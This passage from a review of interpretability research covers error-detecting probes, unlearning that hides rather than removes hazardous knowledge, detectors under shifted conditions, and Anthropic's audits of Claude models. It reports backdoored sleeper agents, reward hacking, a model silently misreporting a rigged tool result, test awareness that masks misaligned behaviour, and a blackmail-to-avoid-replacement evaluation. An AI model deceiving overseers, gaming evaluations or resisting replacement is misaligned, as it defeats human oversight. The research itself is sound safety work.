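3. Average the sentence's activations at one layer into a second vector, to represent the written reasoning.
4. Link each set of vectors into a graph of the whole text, and measure how poorly the two graphs match.

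Training makes the mismatch small for reasoning that human annotators judged faithful and large for the rest. The table shows accuracy on reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B. CRV is an earlier method that traces every token.

| Questions | CIE-Scorer | CRV | Language model as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69.0% | out of memory | 52.9% |
| Common misconceptions | 78.0% | 68.0% | 61.1% |
| Algebra | 77.0% | 63.0% | 73.7% |
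| Biology | 78.0% | out of memory | 70.2% |

CIE-Scorer used about half as much memory as CRV and ran 68 percent faster on the misconceptions and 47 percent faster on algebra, but Shen and colleagues don't give absolute figures per answer. CIE-Scorer and CRV were both trained on labeled examples, while most of the other methods weren't, which accounts for an unknown part of the lead. Transfer to and from algebra was weak. The annotators applied criteria to the written reasoning and couldn't see the computation, so high accuracy means agreement with their judgments and doesn't establish that the graphs capture how the model reached its answer.

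### What activations add to the output

A detector can work well on its own but add little to the evidence already in the output. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) measured both its standalone performance and what it added on the same questions. They trained a strong baseline on the prompt, the answer's text and format, token probabilities and agreement between samples, then added a probe's score. One task was recalling identifiers from cybersecurity catalogs, with nonexistent identifiers counted as errors, and the other was multiple choice. The table gives the AUROCs.

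| Model and task | Output signals | Activations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

The recall task left almost no room for improvement. The identifier alone gave an AUROC of 0.983 for Qwen, and the same identifiers could appear in the training and test data, so a classifier could learn which ones were invented. The multiple-choice task is more informative, and adding the activations raised AUROC by 0.03 to 0.06 there. When Li and colleagues included Llama's full explanation among the output signals, the gain from its activations fell from 0.060 to 0.039, so a baseline without the explanation would have overstated the activations' value.

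The multiple-choice results still support using probes to save computation, because a probe on one activation did at least as well as a baseline that included repeated sampling. Li and colleagues leave open whether the combined score is better calibrated.

### Truth, familiarity or difficulty?

A probe can predict errors without detecting whether the model's answers are true. It might instead detect unfamiliar names or hard questions, where models make more mistakes.

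The evidence is strongest for familiarity, because the experiments on known and unknown names changed the features as well as reading them. Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature in an older Gemma model that separated wrong from right answers with an AUROC of 0.73, even after they excluded refusals. In ordinary text it was active on phrases such as "remains under investigation", so it seems to represent that something is unknown rather than false.

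Question difficulty explains much of the rest. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compares a probe with baselines that use only features of the prompt, including which of three categories a question belongs to. Accuracy in these categories was 62, 33 and 20 percent. The probe was only 2.4 points better than the best baseline at predicting correctness, a difference within the noise, and it was 2.5 points worse on questions about obscure subjects. The paper distinguishes correctness from refusal. The model's activations must encode whether it will refuse or make something up, because its own computation determines that, but they need not encode whether an answer is correct, which depends on the world.

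Researchers can test whether a probe detects more than a question's difficulty by comparing two answers to the same question. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) did this with a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times per token. A probe predicted correctness on logic puzzles from the first 48 tokens of reasoning, before the model had stated an answer, with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token confidence. On a second set of questions, token confidence combined with simple facts about the question did about as well as the probe. But when one answer to a question was right and another wrong, the probe scored the right one higher 74 percent of the time.

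Difficulty can't explain that result, but it rests on 73 pairs, so the margin of error is about 10 points. A language model fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens did about as well, so much of the signal was also in the text. The early cutoff was essential because in an older test that stopped just before the final-answer line, 56 percent of the answers had already stated the correct conclusion. The probe in that test could have been reading an answer instead of predicting one.

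Kirin also found that keeping only the 70 percent of answers with the highest probe scores raised accuracy by 4.2 points. However, once several finished answers to a question were available, the early probe added nothing measurable beyond what their agreement already showed.

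## Whether edits and detectors can be bypassed

Researchers usually test an edit or a detector on inputs similar to those they used to build it. A bypass is a failure on other kinds of input, and it takes a different form for each of the four approaches.

| Approach | Form of bypass | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing | A second pathway, missing from the circuit, produces the same behavior | A direct link from "Dallas" to "Austin" still works after researchers suppress "Texas" |
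| Geometry | The information lies outside the probed direction | A "Texas" probe gives a low score while another direction still carries the state |
| Editing | Old knowledge survives the edit | The model places Dallas in Ohio but returns to Texas in a longer answer |
| Calibration | Confidence stays high on unfamiliar input | The model gives 0.95 to a capital for a state that doesn't exist |

### Redundancy and self-repair

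Blocking one pathway may not change the model's answer because other pathways already produce it. Every layer adds to the same residual stream, so many components can promote "Austin" at once. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese press article on the neuron studies by Shone and Dunlap, reports that for 15 of 18 facts, removing the fact required changing between 44 and 273 neurons. When the researchers disabled the neurons for who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model answered Borges, another Latin American writer, instead of García Márquez.

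In self-repair, the remaining components change what they contribute after the intervention. Researchers measure it as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the part's direct effect

Suppose an attention head directly adds 2.0 to the logit for "Austin". Removing the head changes this direct effect by −2.0. If the logit falls by only 0.5, self-repair is −0.5 − (−2.0) = 1.5.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports measurements of self-repair for single attention heads in Pythia-1B, a small open model, on a million tokens of its training text. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the tokens where they mattered most. The repair was incomplete, so removing a head usually still left a small but noticeable drop.

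Some self-repair occurred even when heads in the last layer were removed, although no attention or MLP layer comes after them. The final normalization, through which entropy neurons adjust confidence, can produce this effect. If removing a head shortens the final vector from length 5 to length 4, normalization scales up what remains by 5/4. If the head had supplied 2.0 of a logit of 6.0, the new logit is 4.0 × 1.25 = 5.0, so normalization restores half of what was lost.

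When researchers disable the name movers in GPT-2 Small's circuit for names, backup heads take over the copying, but weaker suppression also contributes to the recovery. The circuit's negative heads attend to a name more strongly when earlier heads promote it, and then lower its logit. With the name movers disabled, the negative heads attend to the name less and suppress it less. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair in this task to two negative heads. This part of the recovery doesn't require a spare copy of the mechanism.

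A single search can miss backups that stay inactive while the main pathway works. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026), a study of models that process both images and text, therefore repeats the search for up to three rounds, holding the neurons already found at a fixed average. This can expose a backup but can't rule out others.

### Hidden or removed?

Removing knowledge is the hardest test of editing, because an edit can change a model's answer while the old fact remains in the model. For example, an edit might make a model place Dallas in Ohio by adding 6 to the logit for "Ohio", while an untouched layer still adds 4 to the logit for "Texas". If rewording the prompt halves the edit's contribution to 3, the model answers "Texas" again. This is a minor problem for a fact about Dallas, but a serious one if the edit was meant to remove hazardous knowledge.

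Unlearning methods train a finished model further to remove its knowledge of one subject and keep everything else. Researchers often test them on WMDP, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Guessing scores 25 percent, so a model that scores near that level appears to have forgotten the material. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (November 2026) still treats lower accuracy on WMDP as stronger forgetting.

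A model that retains the relevant knowledge could also score 25 percent if it can no longer match the correct answer to its letter. Shone and Dunlap checked for this in November 2026 for the Anthropic Fellows Program. They used public checkpoints, or saved versions of models, that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP. By 新智元's account, there were 23 checkpoints and 1,987 questions. Besides running the usual test, they removed the letters and compared the probabilities the model gave to the text of each answer. In 14 of the 23 checkpoints, the correct answer still ranked first on most of the questions the model had answered correctly before unlearning. Some checkpoints had scored close to 25 percent on the usual test.

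This is good evidence that the usual test overstates forgetting, though it doesn't measure exactly how much knowledge survived. Even a model that never saw the material could rank more than a quarter of the correct options first, because some may be easy to guess from their wording.

The neurons gave more direct evidence, which suggested that unlearning lowers the score in two ways. In some checkpoints, cybersecurity text triggered a disturbance in the model's computation, which Shone and Dunlap compare to a backdoor. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way. In the other checkpoints, the answer seemed to form in the middle layers and then be overridden near the output. Four methods had this effect, including gradient ascent, which trains a model to make the unwanted text less probable. They amplified neurons that were already active on all kinds of text,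 typically by a factor of 3 to 50.

Shone and Dunlap then tried to undo these changes. In several checkpoints, resetting a few dozen of the model's about 460,000 neurons to their earlier state put some of the correct answers back in first place. Two other unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, had shifted the activations on cybersecurity questions in a common direction. Removing that direction raised the share of correct answers in first place from 32–47 percent to 72–84 percent. These checkpoints started below half, so they were probably not among the 14. Passing the probability test therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone either.

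Resetting neurons requires the original model, which already has the knowledge, so it is more a diagnostic than a realistic attack. In 2024, Deeb and Roger tested recovery without the original model by fine-tuning unlearned models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to remove, then measuring accuracy on others that couldn't be deduced from them. Accuracy on this second group returned to 88 percent of its original level. Because these facts weren't in the new training data, the models must have kept them.

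Recovering facts that a model was made to forget doesn't always require access to its weights. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study in which researchers varied the questions and prompts after models had passed standard tests of forgetting. They recovered the facts in up to 84.3 percent of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

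A test can also be uninformative because the model already scored low on it before unlearning. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) measures forgetting partly by word overlap with a reference text. Qwen2.5 7B scored only 0.06 to 0.11 on the paper's three topics before any unlearning, so a fall to zero is very weak evidence of forgetting.

### Why removal is difficult

Training that penalizes an output can suppress it without removing the mechanism that produces it. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) cites an example from 2024 in which preference training to make a model less toxic left the vectors that promote toxic text largely intact. Many small changes had shifted the activations so that the model avoided using these vectors. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR)* (2025) concludes more generally that methods relying only on backpropagation deactivate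 capabilities without removing them.

One remedy is to choose more carefully which weights to change. *Robust Knowledge Unlearning via Mechanistic Localizations* reports that when researchers confined unlearning to components involved in recalling facts, it held up better against different question formats and attempts to reteach the material, and had fewer side effects. Hase and colleagues had found that causal tracing hardly predicts where an edit works, but location may matter more when the edit must also prevent the old answer from returning.

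Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, suspect that existing unlearning methods fail partly because they don't change the embedding layer, which supplies each token's first vector. If the vector for a name still carries associations with the forgotten subject, later layers receive them whenever the name appears. EMBER, their add-on to these methods, therefore edits the embeddings as well.

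The alternative is to keep the knowledge out of the main weights from the start. The simplest way is to filter the training data, but then every combination of included and excluded subjects needs its own training run. Anthropic tested a method called GRAM that produces several such combinations from one run. Researchers trained a model on web text, code and scientific papers, and routed what it learned about virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a niche programming language into separate modules.

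Deleting a GRAM module removed the capability about as well as never training on that subject, without hurting general performance. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training on a small amount of harmful data. GRAM resisted this about as well as data filtering did, and better than an unlearning technique applied after training. The comparison favors deciding before training which capabilities should be removable, but this doesn't help with existing models. The test covers only small amounts of retraining data. Even a model that never learned a subject can use a document about it in the prompt.

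### Detectors under changed conditions

A probe measures activations along only one direction. The toy "Texas" probe with w = (4, −4) and b = −4 gives the activations (3, 1) and (8, 6) the same score because they differ only along (1, 1). It would miss anything the model encoded along that direction.

A direction that detects a behavior may also fail to control it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues built a direction from six of the questions that MacDiarmid and colleagues had used to detect sleeper agents. They steered 16 backdoored models with it, each with at most 8 billion parameters, and it was no better than random directions at switching the backdoors off. A direction computed from the trigger worked better, but someone checking an unfamiliar model wouldn't know the trigger. They also found that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers.

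Detectors usually perform worse in a new domain, even when nobody is trying to defeat them. For example, the error detector based on attribution graphs lost most of its advantage on code in a language it wasn't trained on. Training a probe to predict something else can reduce this loss: probes for semantic entropy did better on new datasets than probes for correctness.

A detection threshold chosen on short texts may not suit long ones. Suppose a probe gives a score of 5 to each of 20 relevant tokens and zero to all others. The average score is 1.0 in a text of 100 tokens but 0.01 in one of 10,000, so a threshold of 0.5 would catch only the short text. Using the highest score instead of the average avoids this dilution but causes more false alarms as texts get longer. If one ordinary token in 10,000 exceeds the threshold by chance, the chance of a false alarm is 1 percent for a harmless text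 of 100 tokens and 63 percent for one of 10,000. Thresholds therefore need testing on texts as long as those in use.

A later model version may need a new probe. If developers train the new model from scratch, its activation space has different coordinates, and the old direction has no meaning there. Fine-tuning changes less. Ferrando and colleagues' features for unknown names came from a base model and still controlled refusal in its chat version. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. Even if a direction still works, the error rate at a given score can change, as it can after many edits, so developers still need fresh labeled examples to set the threshold.

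Unfamiliar input can also make a detector's confidence meaningless. Given the activation (10, 2), the toy probe reports a probability of "Texas" that is almost 1. Under the formula that generated the toy data, this activation would represent a city of size 2 with four times the Texas component of a real Texas city. Nothing like it was in the training data, yet the probe's confidence is higher than for any real city because its score keeps growing with distance from the boundary. Researchers can measure how far a new activation is from the training examples and disregard the probability when the distance is large, but this check misses wrong answers that accompany familiar-looking activations.

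Detectors can also fail when inputs or training work against them. *Seamless Deception* (2026) reports that larger language models are better at concealing knowledge.

Auditors can identify more hidden behaviors when they combine a model's outputs with evidence from its internals. Shone and Dunlap had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 58 fine-tuned models with hidden behaviors, three times each, without telling it what the models had learned. According to 新智元, it identified the behavior in 40 percent of audits when it saw only outputs. The rate rose to 61 percent when it could also steer each model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and to 75 percent when it could read neurons too. One model would discuss Israeli food only if the year was 2027. The audit prompts never mentioned that year, so the behavior never appeared in the outputs, but the auditor with neuron readings identified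 it all three times.

These readings compare each neuron with its counterpart in the original model, so the method needs both sets of weights. Claude Opus 5.5 also graded the audits using descriptions of the training that a real auditor wouldn't have. The 75 percent covers only models with something to find, so it doesn't measure how often the auditor would wrongly flag the ten clean models in the study.

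## Combining the methods to explain behavior and to monitor uncertainty

Explaining a model's behavior and monitoring its uncertainty can use the same tools, but in a different order. A researcher who wants to know why a model answered "Austin" can spend a day on that one prompt. An explanation requires detail and causal evidence, so researchers keep adding tests until the alternatives look unlikely. When they monitor a million answers to find which ones to distrust, they can give most answers almost no time or compute. They therefore start with a score that is quick to compute for every answer and use the slower tools last, on only a small share of cases.

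### Explaining one answer

For the Dallas prompt, a reasonable order is:

1. Train a simple probe at each layer to read a city's state from the activations, and note the layers and tokens where it works on new cities.
2. Build an attribution graph, or read the activations in those layers as words, and write down a hypothesis about the steps.
3. Intervene on the activations and compare the answer with the one the hypothesis predicts.
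4. Edit a copy of the model to place Dallas in Ohio, and ask for the capital again.
5. Test the edited copy's general ability and calibration.

The probes can quickly narrow the search to a few layers, but, as in the line-breaking study, they help little until researchers know what to look for. Those without a candidate such as "the state" should therefore skip to the second step.

Lenses can suggest hypotheses using little compute, and they are improving. The Jacobian lens averages gradients over many token positions, and some of these gradients are very noisy. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J++ lens, a version that groups the activations at each layer into clusters and fits a separate Jacobian to each. It then combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In their preliminary tests, it showed the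 intermediate concepts in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original lens. If "Texas" appeared in such a reading of the Dallas prompt, researchers would have a reason to suspect the two-step route before training a transcoder.

The California swap in Claude 3.5 Haiku is an example of the third step. The edit in the fourth step adds a test that doesn't depend on anyone's choice of features. If the answer depends on the state the model assigns to Dallas, it should become "Columbus", but the other possible outcomes are informative too:

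| Answer after the edit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Columbus | The edited model gets to the capital through the state |
| Ohio | The new fact took effect, but the model stopped at the intermediate step |
| Austin | A direct link from Dallas to Austin survives, or the edit acts where this question doesn't use it |

Only the answer "Columbus" is fairly clear evidence about the route. If the model answers "Austin", there is reason to return to the graph and suppress the direct edges from "Dallas".

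The last step matters even if the researchers plan to delete the edited copy, because a model damaged by the edit might fail to answer "Columbus" for reasons unrelated to Texas. If developers deploy the copy, they also have to reset any confidence thresholds.

### Monitoring many answers

To monitor uncertainty, the same tools go roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Compute the output confidence for every answer, and calibrate it on labeled questions that resemble those in actual use.
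2. Add the score of an activation probe, and keep it only if the combination beats output confidence alone on new questions.
3. For answers that look doubtful, sample several more and measure how much they differ in meaning.
4. Send the cases that are still doubtful to a person, a search system or an attribution graph.

Output confidence comes first because the model has already computed it, and because it sets the baseline that a probe has to beat.

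Suppose the calibrated confidence in "Austin" is 0.92, the threshold is 0.7, and the probe does not flag the answer. The system returns it without building an attribution graph. Now suppose the question names a small town instead of Dallas, and the confidence is 0.55. The system samples ten more answers, which include four different capitals. An attribution graph may then be worth building. If it contains no features for the right state, looking up the town might fix the answer.

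A misconception that the model repeats with high confidence can pass every stage, so operators also need to check a random sample of unflagged answers. If none of 300 sampled answers is wrong, the error rate among unflagged answers is probably below 1 percent.

Probes can monitor behavior other than factual errors. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect, in real time, when a model is earning rewards by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Training such probes usually takes labeled examples. Developers who have no labeled examples could start with individual neurons, which Shone and Dunlap found generally detect harmful text better than keyword or similarity search.

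### Why most alarms can be false

Whether a monitor is usable depends heavily on how common the problem is. If a share r of cases is bad, and the detector catches a share t of the bad cases and wrongly flags a share f of the good ones, then

share of alarms that are right = rt / (rt + (1 − r)f)

Take a detector that catches 98 percent of bad cases and wrongly flags 2 percent of good ones. These are its results on a million answers:

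| Bad cases | Caught | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 8 | 122,500 | 17,500 | 87.5% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,800 | 19,800 | 33% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 980 | 19,980 | about 5% |

The detector's AUROC is the same in every row. Claude Fable 5.2 answered wrongly about one time in eight on the AA-Omniscience test, so a detector this good would be very useful for catching errors on hard factual questions. But for a rare problem, reviewers would have to check about 21 alarms to find one real case.

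Raising the threshold makes a larger share of alarms right, but the detector misses more bad cases. If a stricter setting catches 80 percent of the bad cases and flags 0.1 percent of the good ones, then at one bad case in 1,000, 44 percent of alarms are right, but the detector misses 200 bad cases instead of 20. Another option is to run a second detector on the cases flagged at the original threshold. If it also catches 98 percent of bad cases and flags 2 percent of good ones, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, about 960 bad cases and 400 false alarms remain, so 71 percent of alarms are right. Assuming independence is optimistic, because an unusual name might trigger both a confidence score and a probe if both depend on the same computation.

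The early stages also determine how much the later ones cost. Patel and colleagues' pipeline annotates a small attribution graph for five cents. At that price, annotating a graph for each of the roughly 21,000 alarms would cost about $1,050, compared with $50,000 for all million answers. Building the graphs would cost extra.

### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic combined several methods in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into written explanations, to suggest possible causes of odd behavior. They then looked for evidence that didn't depend on the explanations.

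Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the explanations referred to Russian before the prompt had mentioned vodka. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne". They then counted references to languages in the explanations for five transcripts, each with a switch to a different language. The explanations referred to the language of the reply well before the model used it, while references to other foreign languages stayed near zero.

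The model seemed fixated on guessing the user's native language from faint cues. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, with prompts translated into English but responses left in the original language. They found such examples in the training data, which is good corroboration because the examples exist whether or not the explanations are accurate. Proving that they caused the language switching would take a further test, such as retraining the model without them.

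In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and rigged its code tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool and later went back to that answer. An attribution graph supported this, showing that features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem and influenced the final answer more strongly than the tool's result did. The explanations also referred to deception, but only at the token where the model misreported the result. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive. The graph doesn't test that interpretation, so it is less secure than the account of how the model reached 491.

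The audit also suggested that Opus 4.6 sometimes suspected a test without saying so. In one simulation, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It declined, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but one explanation included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so the researchers checked whether the readings changed when they should. They took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the transcript as "aware" if the explanation for at least one of them referred to an evaluation. Only 2 of 50 transcripts from internal coding work counted as aware, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, more than 5 percent of transcripts counted as aware, and on seven of those 10 the model never voiced any suspicion.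 When the researchers rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic, the rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

A steering test gave weaker support. Adding a vector for evaluation awareness raised the rate on six evaluations, and subtracting it lowered the rate. However, the steering changed the activations at every layer, including the one the autoencoder reads, so the explanations may partly have described the added vector.

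These rates are not calibrated probabilities. If each explanation had an independent 1 percent chance of a false reference to testing, the rule that at least one of 50 explanations must mention testing would flag 39 percent of transcripts by chance. The method can also miss real cases. On the blackmail scenario, it flagged fewer transcripts than a check of the model's own written statements did, apparently because the randomly chosen tokens often fell outside the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare evaluations or conditions.

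They also tested the autoencoders on a model with a known flaw, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit supposed biases in reward models, which it had learned about from documents describing a fictional Oxford study. AI agents equipped with an autoencoder could identify this root cause without access to the training data, while SAEs didn't reliably help. When the agents had access to the pretraining data, searching it was effective by itself and the autoencoder added nothing. Autoencoders trained on a later layer described only individual biases, not the model's knowledge that they were reward-model biases.

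### Full understanding or immediate usefulness?

Researchers disagree about whether work like this audit should be the main aim of interpretability. The more ambitious goal is to reverse-engineer models completely by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how those parts interact. In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more of this work and predicted something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

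Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, responded that more than a decade of such research had produced almost nothing useful. They argue that models are complex systems, like the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking every molecule. A model's weights can take up terabytes, and an explanation short enough for a person to grasp would leave out the unusual cases where many risks arise. One of their examples is a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, in which researchers took months to find the parts involved in one task. Those parts worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to start from patterns across many neurons, as representation engineering does when it finds and adjusts directions for properties such as honesty.

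The argument about size is convincing against a short explanation of a whole model, but less so against an explanation of one behavior, such as the Dallas graph, which doesn't have to summarize everything Claude 3.5 Haiku knows. The point about unusual cases is harder to answer, since a circuit found on one set of prompts may miss the route the model takes on another. In an interview Wiblin recorded in July 2025, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, argued that identifying 90 percent of a model's concepts 90 percent of the time could still be a great help if other techniques cover the gaps.

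In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had moved away from complete reverse-engineering. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring progress with "proxy tasks", testable problems connected to a real safety goal. Its main example is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behavior on existing tests had dropped to zero, largely because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a vector for evaluation awareness, the rate rose to about 8 percent. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed out that simple steering had been more effective in this case than complex methods.

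The team also criticized its own work on SAEs, having spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity without knowing how much error would be acceptable for any practical purpose. It learned more from specific tasks. For example, it had expected probes built on SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Nanda and colleagues don't say that ambitious work should stop, but they now recommend starting with prompting, steering, probes or the model's written reasoning, and developing something more complex only if these fail.

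In the comments on the post, Hendrycks welcomed the change and called the outcome foreseeable. Another commenter objected that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would be good for. One reply was that most progress comes from incremental work, which can reduce risk substantially even if it never solves the whole problem.

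*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that performance measures will displace understanding. Interpretability methods require extra resources, and if researchers compare them only with methods that ignore the model's internals, they will keep the ones that score well, whether or not those methods explain anything. The paper's example is natural language autoencoders, whose explanations can describe thoughts the model never had and can't be traced to specific parts of an activation. These criticisms are fair, but in the Opus 4.6 audit the researchers treated the explanations as leads, and the faulty training examples were real.

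Anthropic's interpretability team has since moved in a similar direction. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new research that describes model cognition at different levels of abstraction. One reason is that written reasoning is becoming harder to monitor as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so internal signals are more valuable. Another is the need to investigate misconduct by AI systems, including cyberattacks on real targets and attempts to hide forbidden actions.

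The results of the two audits are evidence against the claim that looking inside models has produced almost nothing. They are weaker evidence for complete reverse-engineering, since the audits relied mostly on steering and written explanations, neither of which requires a full account of a mechanism. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an attribution graph, a tool that came out of the effort to reverse-engineer models completely, to check why Opus 4.6 had reported 491.
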